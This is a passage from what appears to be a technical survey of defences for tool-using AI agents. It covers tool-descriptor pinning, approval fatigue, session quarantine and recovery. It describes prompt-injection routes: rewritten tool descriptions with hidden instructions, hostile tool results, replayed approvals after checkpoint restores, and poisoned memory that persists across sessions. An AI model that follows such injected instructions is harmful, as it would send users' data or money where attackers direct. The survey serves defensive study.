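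They then tested the whole rule on 600 artificial schema changes, 330 of which widened a tool's authority. An earlier version, which conference reviewers had already seen, let 27 of the 330 through without asking for a new approval. In 24 of those, the change removed an argument that had been required or had a default. Removing such an argument lets the server choose its value, even though it looks like a reduction in authority. If an email tool stopped taking a recipient, for example, the server would choose where the email went. The proof was still valid because it assumed the containments were correct, and the software had got them wrong.

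The corrected rule missed none of the 330, and none of 333 widenings in a second artificial set. The correction did not change the default rule's count of 645 on the real releases. But the researchers designed both the rule and the test changes, so both could overlook the same problem. This had already happened once, when the independent check they built for the release study missed the same kind of disappearing argument.

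The proof applies to a tool's real effects only if the server does no more than the tool's arguments allow. A provider that changes its code while keeping the same schema breaks that assumption.

### The case for pinning

Pinning needs only a test of whether two descriptors are the same, which a developer can write in a few lines and a reviewer can check in minutes. SchemaCaps needs a containment checker, which has known gaps. Its earlier version decided a typical change in 22 milliseconds, but the slowest decision took 10.5 seconds, and calls had to wait until it finished. Pinning would have caught all 27 missed changes, which show how easily a plausible rule about authority can go wrong.

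Full pinning also catches edited descriptions, which SchemaCaps ignores. In Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration, a client using SchemaCaps would have silently passed the rewritten description to the model if the schema and annotations stayed the same. Of the 2,004 requests under full pinning, 807 concerned only a description or title. These are the only requests in the study that would have exposed a rewritten description behind an unchanged schema, though they seem unnecessary if the danger lies in new arguments.

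A hostile provider that knew the rule could also pair a change in its code with a narrower schema or a reworded description. Full pinning would at least alert the user that something had changed, but SchemaCaps would not. Full pinning therefore seems better for a client connected to a few rarely updated servers. The argument for SchemaCaps gets stronger as updates become too frequent to review.

Strict pinning can also block safe calls. Kim and Kang changed the server release while six calls were pending. On the new release, three calls would still have produced a private result and three would have produced a public one. A policy that let a call run only on the exact release the model had read stopped all six, and a policy that approved the new release as a whole let all six through. Their own method, which uses the server's source code to predict what each call will do, completed the three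 safe calls and blocked the others. Six calls is a small test, and the method needs access to the source code and an expert-reviewed profile of each server. But it can detect some changes that leave the descriptor identical.

### Whether people read approval requests

All of these rules rely on the user to decide sensibly when the client asks for approval. That is doubtful, because people tend to stop reading requests they see often. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls this approval fatigue.

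The largest experiment is in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding task and replaced one approval request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic was making the default in place of manual approval, blocked 89% of the same commands.

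Anthropic had an interest in justifying its product, and the testers had less to lose than real users because they were not working on their own projects. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the fall from 17% to 5% compares different people. Even so, fatigue from the session can hardly explain a refusal rate as low as 17% near the start. Many testers probably never read the requests closely or did not recognise the danger.

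Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission requests in Claude Code. That figure is weaker evidence, since most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. Users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, which is more informative. They evidently do scrutinise some requests, perhaps because plans are easier to judge than commands or appear less often.

Software practitioners describe their own habits similarly. In a survey of 115 in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. But 63.6% said they look more closely when a request is unexpected, which suggests that a rare question about a changed tool might get more attention than frequent questions about commands. *Options, Not Clicks* (Li, Khabra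 and colleagues, 2026) found that only three of 16 participants read requests carefully, and 13 had chosen "Always Allow" just to make the requests go away.

Cutting the number of requests does not by itself make people safer. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions, seven of which went beyond the task. Some participants reviewed each action separately. Others first set standing rules for categories such as spending money or deleting things, which reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9. Yet about 60% of the overreaching actions went through with standing rules, compared with about 40% when participants reviewed every action. Most of the rules required the agent to ask, and participants usually said yes when it did. The two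 designs differed in several ways, so the result does not show that fewer requests caused the worse decisions.

A rule that requires fewer approvals must still cover the changes that attackers could exploit. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated agents making payments and other changes, assuming that each approval request makes the next approval more likely. When only amounts and new payees required approval, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, mostly through actions that did not require it. The numbers depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, but SchemaCaps carries the same risk with edited descriptions.

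The wording of an approval request matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files. In 80 of them the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request had shown a command without making its effect clear. SchemaCaps can make a request clearer by naming the argument that widened, which a client that stores only a hash can't do.

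None of these studies showed people a tool that had changed since they approved it. The closest precedent is a rule much like SchemaCaps that Chrome has long used for its extensions. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, if an update adds a permission serious enough to need a warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts. Chrome does not ask again if the user has already agreed to something broader, as Oliver Dunk explained in reply to Lobanov (2025), *Extension new permissions*.

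Such a request can drive users away. *I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions* describes an update that required control over website settings, including camera and microphone access, only so that the extension could open two pop-up windows. The extension lost 50,000 users within days, compared with about 700 on a normal day. Its developer, Maddock, then made the permission optional, so losing users led at least one honest developer to ask for less. He suspects that most of those who left had not used the extension for some time. If so, many of them may never have considered the permission and may have just seen no reason to turn a forgotten extension back on.

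## Session quarantine and recovery

A client that finds a changed descriptor or a suspicious result has to decide how much of the agent's work to stop. It can withhold one result, hide one tool, refuse every call in the session or stop the task. None of these responses can undo what the agent did before the check failed, such as sending an email.

### Four sizes of block

The narrowest form of quarantine holds a single tool response. Trail of Bits' wrapper, mcp-context-protector, can pass every tool response to a guardrail the user chooses. If the guardrail detects an injection, the wrapper saves the response to a quarantine file and gives the agent an error message instead. The user can read the saved response in a command-line program and mark it as safe. The agent can then fetch the original with the `quarantine_release` tool. The documentation mentions no time limit, so a response apparently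 stays in quarantine until someone reviews it. The company released the feature in beta in July 2025 and reported no tests of it.

The guardrail reads a result only after the call has run. If the wrapper withholds a payment tool's reply, the payment has still gone through, and an agent that sees only an error might try to pay again.

The prototype proxy in *SchemaCaps* hides one tool at a time, so the server's other tools keep working. If the server's identity changes, the proxy suspends all of them. The researchers replayed six real updates that had widened a tool, including Desktop Commander's `shell` argument, and the proxy's rule suspended the tool each time. They used only the published tool lists, without running the servers or a live model.

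The *Tool-Level Quarantine* documentation for MCPProxy, another proxy, describes a similar block that prevents an agent from finding or calling a changed tool until a person approves it. The review screen also has an "Approve All" button, so a hurried user can lift several blocks without reading the changes.

Node9 (2026), a security program for coding agents, quarantines a session when an MCP server's tool definitions change. Its gateway sits between the agent and the server and stores a hash of each tool's name, description and input schema at the first connection. If the hashes differ at a later connection, the gateway blocks every tool call until a person approves the change. It also blocks calls if the stored hashes are corrupt. Each gateway wraps one server, so the block probably doesn't extend to the agent's other servers.

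To accept a change, the user runs a command that deletes the stored hashes, and the gateway records new ones at the next connection. If the provider changes its tools again between the review and that connection, an unreviewed version could therefore be approved. Node9's README lists session quarantine as a feature of the installable program but gives no test results.

The session adapter in *Tool Definition Pinning* can end a session when the tool list changes, then reject that session's identifier until a stored marker expires. In a milder setting, the session continues with only the unchanged tools. Neither setting requires anyone to review the change, because a new session accepts the current list as its baseline.

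SHIELD comes closest to stopping a task, although it formally blocks only individual replies. If the server is withholding data that the agent can't get elsewhere, the task cannot continue, which Rostamzadeh and colleagues call a "fail-closed halt". They describe no way for a user to release a blocked reply. SHIELD's slowest check, which uses a language model, can run in the background to avoid delaying the agent, but the agent might then act on a reply before the check finishes.

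| System | What it blocks | What ends the block | Status |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mcp-context-protector | One suspicious result | The user releases it | Beta release, no published test |
| SchemaCaps proxy | One widened tool | The user approves it, or a later release is no wider than the approved one | Prototype, tested with a scripted agent |
| node9-proxy | Every call through the gateway | A person approves the new descriptors | Available to install, no published test |
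| SHIELD | Each reply that departs from the baseline | No release procedure described | Research system, tested with six models |

No published experiment measures how much harm session quarantine prevents. SHIELD's results don't provide this measurement, because they combine the accuracy of its detector with the effect of blocking single replies. A direct test would give agents the same tasks and the same failed check, with and without quarantine, and count harmful calls and unfinished tasks.

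### A descriptor that changes after the third call

Suppose a user asks the invoice agent to email the March invoice to the accountant and then to the customer, and keep a record of both. The agent reads the invoice with a file tool, looks up the accountant with `find_contact`, and sends the first email. The contacts provider then adds hidden instructions to the description of `find_contact`. The client fetches the new tool list and finds the mismatch before the model reads the new description. The scope of the block determines which of the four remaining calls go ahead.

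| Remaining call | Withhold suspicious results | Hide the changed tool | Refuse all calls to the contacts server | Refuse all calls in the conversation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4. Look up the customer with `find_contact` | Runs | Stopped | Stopped | Stopped |
| 5. Add a note with another contacts tool | Runs | Runs | Stopped | Stopped |
| 6. Email the customer | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stopped |
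| 7. Save a record with the file tool | Runs | Runs | Runs | Stopped |

A system that checks only results has no basis for stopping the fourth call, because the change is in the descriptor, though it might withhold the reply if the reply also contains an injection. Node9's gateway would probably miss the change until the next connection, since its README describes comparing hashes when a connection starts. It would block the contacts server then, after all seven calls had run.

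If the client hides only the changed tool, the agent can still make the sixth call but has no address for the customer. The client should make the refusal explicit, because the agents that Kaynar and colleagues tested were more honest about outright refusals than about partial data.

Refusing every call in the conversation seems excessive if the client catches the change before the model reads the new description, since the email and file tools are unaffected. It makes more sense once the model has read the description, because hiding `find_contact` would then leave the attacker's instructions in the conversation. They could still influence the sixth and seventh calls, much as in Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration.

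The blocks don't affect the first three calls. The accountant's mailbox has the invoice, and the contacts provider has whatever the agent sent in its query. The failed check doesn't show whether the address from the second call was genuine, because a provider can return false data before it changes its descriptor. The user would need to check where the first email went.

### Why clearing the context does not undo an action

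After a failed check, a client can delete the conversation or return it to an earlier point. This changes what the model reads next, but "rolling back the message history does not roll back the world" (El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues, 2026, *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*). Any email the agent sent is still on the recipient's mail server, and any record it wrote is still in someone's database.

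By "drift" they mean an agent's departure from its task, whether an injection or its own mistake caused it, and not a change by a provider. The right repair depends on what the agent did after it left the task:

- If it only read data and the cause was a passing error, returning to an earlier point in the conversation is enough.
- If it only read data but the cause is still there, such as a hostile email in the inbox, it also needs a warning, or it may follow the same instructions again.
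- If it wrote anything, someone has to repair the outside system as well as the conversation.

El Hamraoui and colleagues call a write irreversible if the agent has no operation that can restore the earlier state from the information it has at that moment. Reversibility therefore depends on records as well as tools. An agent that overwrites a customer's phone number can restore the old one only if it still has a record of it. If the only copy is in the conversation, clearing the context makes the overwrite irreversible.

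The recovery system starts from a step that another program has flagged as possibly off-task. A small language model works backwards from there, judging whether each step served the user's request. For each step that didn't, it lists the successful writes and uses the tools' documentation to judge which ones the agent could reverse. It stops after several consecutive steps that fit the task. If it finds only reads among the off-task steps, the system returns the conversation to the point before those steps began. If it finds any write, the system sends a report to a person.

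The researchers tested this on 40 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday applications, by inserting a malicious instruction into the agent's history. An agent using GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, scored 35.3% for task completion without the attack and 0% with it. The recovery system raised the score to 27.5%. In a second test, the hostile text stayed where the agent would read it again, so the recovery system had to pass a warning to the agent. GPT-4o then scored 35.0%, compared with 42.5% without an attack. The weaker GPT-4o-mini often failed to use the warning and scored 7.5%, compared with 20.0% without an attack.

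These results cover only attacks that made the agent read data, and they exclude tasks that the system unnecessarily passed to a person. The study leaves automatic reversal of writes to future work, so it provides no evidence on how well an agent can clean up after a harmful write.

### Restarting can repeat the action

Restoring an agent to an earlier checkpoint can cause new harm if it erases the agent's record of what it has already done. Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ACRFence*, had an agent transfer money through a simulated bank that rejected duplicate reference numbers, then restored the agent to a checkpoint from before the transfer. The agent repeated the transfer with a new reference number, and the bank treated it as a separate payment. This duplicate payment occurred in all ten trials with the restore and in none of the ten without it.

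Ordinary programs usually avoid paying twice after a crash by sending an identical request when they retry, but a language model writes a new request each time. A payee who runs one of the agent's tools could exploit this by returning a reply that crashes the agent just after it pays, so that the agent pays again when the software restores it.

Restoring an agent can also bring back a used approval. Suppose a manager approves the deletion of one customer's data. After the deletion, a dishonest employee rewinds the agent to the moment it received the approval and directs it to delete another customer's data. In the experiment, this attack worked both times when the server checked only the approval's signature, but failed when the server kept a list of used approvals.

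Zheng and colleagues surveyed 12 agent frameworks and found none that ensures a tool call takes effect exactly once. They propose keeping a log of irreversible calls outside the agent. After a restore, a language model would compare each new call with the log. If the new call meant the same thing as a logged one, the agent would get the recorded result without running the call again. If the recipient or another important detail differed, the system would block the call until someone explicitly started a new branch of work. They have not built this system, and they acknowledge that the model making the comparison could misjudge a call or be fooled.

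If the user clears the invoice agent's conversation after a quarantine and repeats the original request, the accountant will probably receive a second copy. That is a nuisance, but with a bill-paying tool, the repeated request could pay a bill twice. The user or client therefore needs to check the record of completed calls before starting again.

Some recovery systems restore more than the conversation. Node9 saves a snapshot every time the agent is about to edit a file, so the user can undo the edit. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) lists research systems that restore files and running processes, including AgentRewind, which saves them together with the agent's context. All of these systems can repair the user's own machine, but they can't recall an email the agent has already sent.

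### Instructions that survive the session

Ending a session does not remove injected text that the agent has saved to memory or a file, as in the email attacks that Zhang and colleagues tested. The next session may read that text without any check failing.

*Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026) separately measures whether the agent saved an injected fact and whether it sent data to the attacker in any session. A defence can make the agent send data less often without making it save fewer injected facts. Session quarantine could have the same limitation, because it might stop an outgoing email but leave the attacker's note in memory for later sessions.

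Reviewing saved material is one alternative to blocking the agent. *Understanding and Mitigating Cross-Session Attacks via Persistent Artifacts in Agent Skill Composition* (2026) tests a system that shows an agent where a saved file came from, presents evidence of tampering and suggests corrections, but leaves the final decision to the agent. Across three agent set-ups under attack, the system lowered attack success and raised completion of the legitimate tasks from 79.6% to 87.5%. Completion improved because the poisoned files had also been causing errors in those tasks. The result supports correcting files but is not evidence for quarantine, and the method relies on the judgement of an agent that the attacker is trying to mislead.

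### Lost work and denial of service

A quarantine stops legitimate work along with any attack, and the more tools it blocks, the more work it disrupts. If every change to a tool's description stopped the whole conversation, a corrected typo in a calendar tool's description could delay an unrelated payment.

A provider could exploit quarantine by repeatedly changing its descriptors. If the client blocks only that provider's tools, the provider gains little, since it could make them unavailable by switching off its server. But if the client blocks the whole conversation, one provider can shut down every other provider's tools. That is a strong reason to limit the block to one server when the model has not yet read the changed text.

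Someone with no control over a tool can also trigger a block. mcp-context-protector withholds a whole response when its guardrail detects an injection, so if a mail tool returned twenty messages at once, one hostile message could keep the agent from reading the other nineteen. The user can release the response, but the agent then receives the hostile message too.

Frequent blocks may also lead people to remove the protection. Trail of Bits warns that users who get too many alerts may stop using MCP security controls.

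### What counts as a session

The session adapter relies on the identifier that older versions of MCP attached to each session. The July 2026 revision removed it, so the adapter has no such identifier to block when a client uses only the new revision. Developers now have to decide where a session begins and ends.

After a prompt injection, it is most useful to quarantine the whole conversation, because hostile text can influence every later call in it. But a wrapper in front of one server doesn't have access to the conversation. Trail of Bits says its wrapper can't use AlignmentCheck for this reason. AlignmentCheck reads an agent's whole message history to check whether a task has departed from the user's goals, so that the application can abort it. The application that holds the conversation therefore has to take part in quarantining it.

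Ending the conversation may not end the work on the server. When it announced the protocol's new revision, the Model Context Protocol project (2026) recommended that servers track continuing work with handles, such as a shopping basket's number, which the model passes back in later calls. The basket can remain on the server after the client deletes the conversation.

An optional extension lets a server answer a call with a handle for a long-running background job. The client uses the handle to check on the job or cancel it. The project removed the request that listed all jobs because servers could not safely limit the list to one client without sessions. A client that quarantines an agent must therefore keep the handles and still be able to send cancellations, or a job that began before the quarantine could run to completion.
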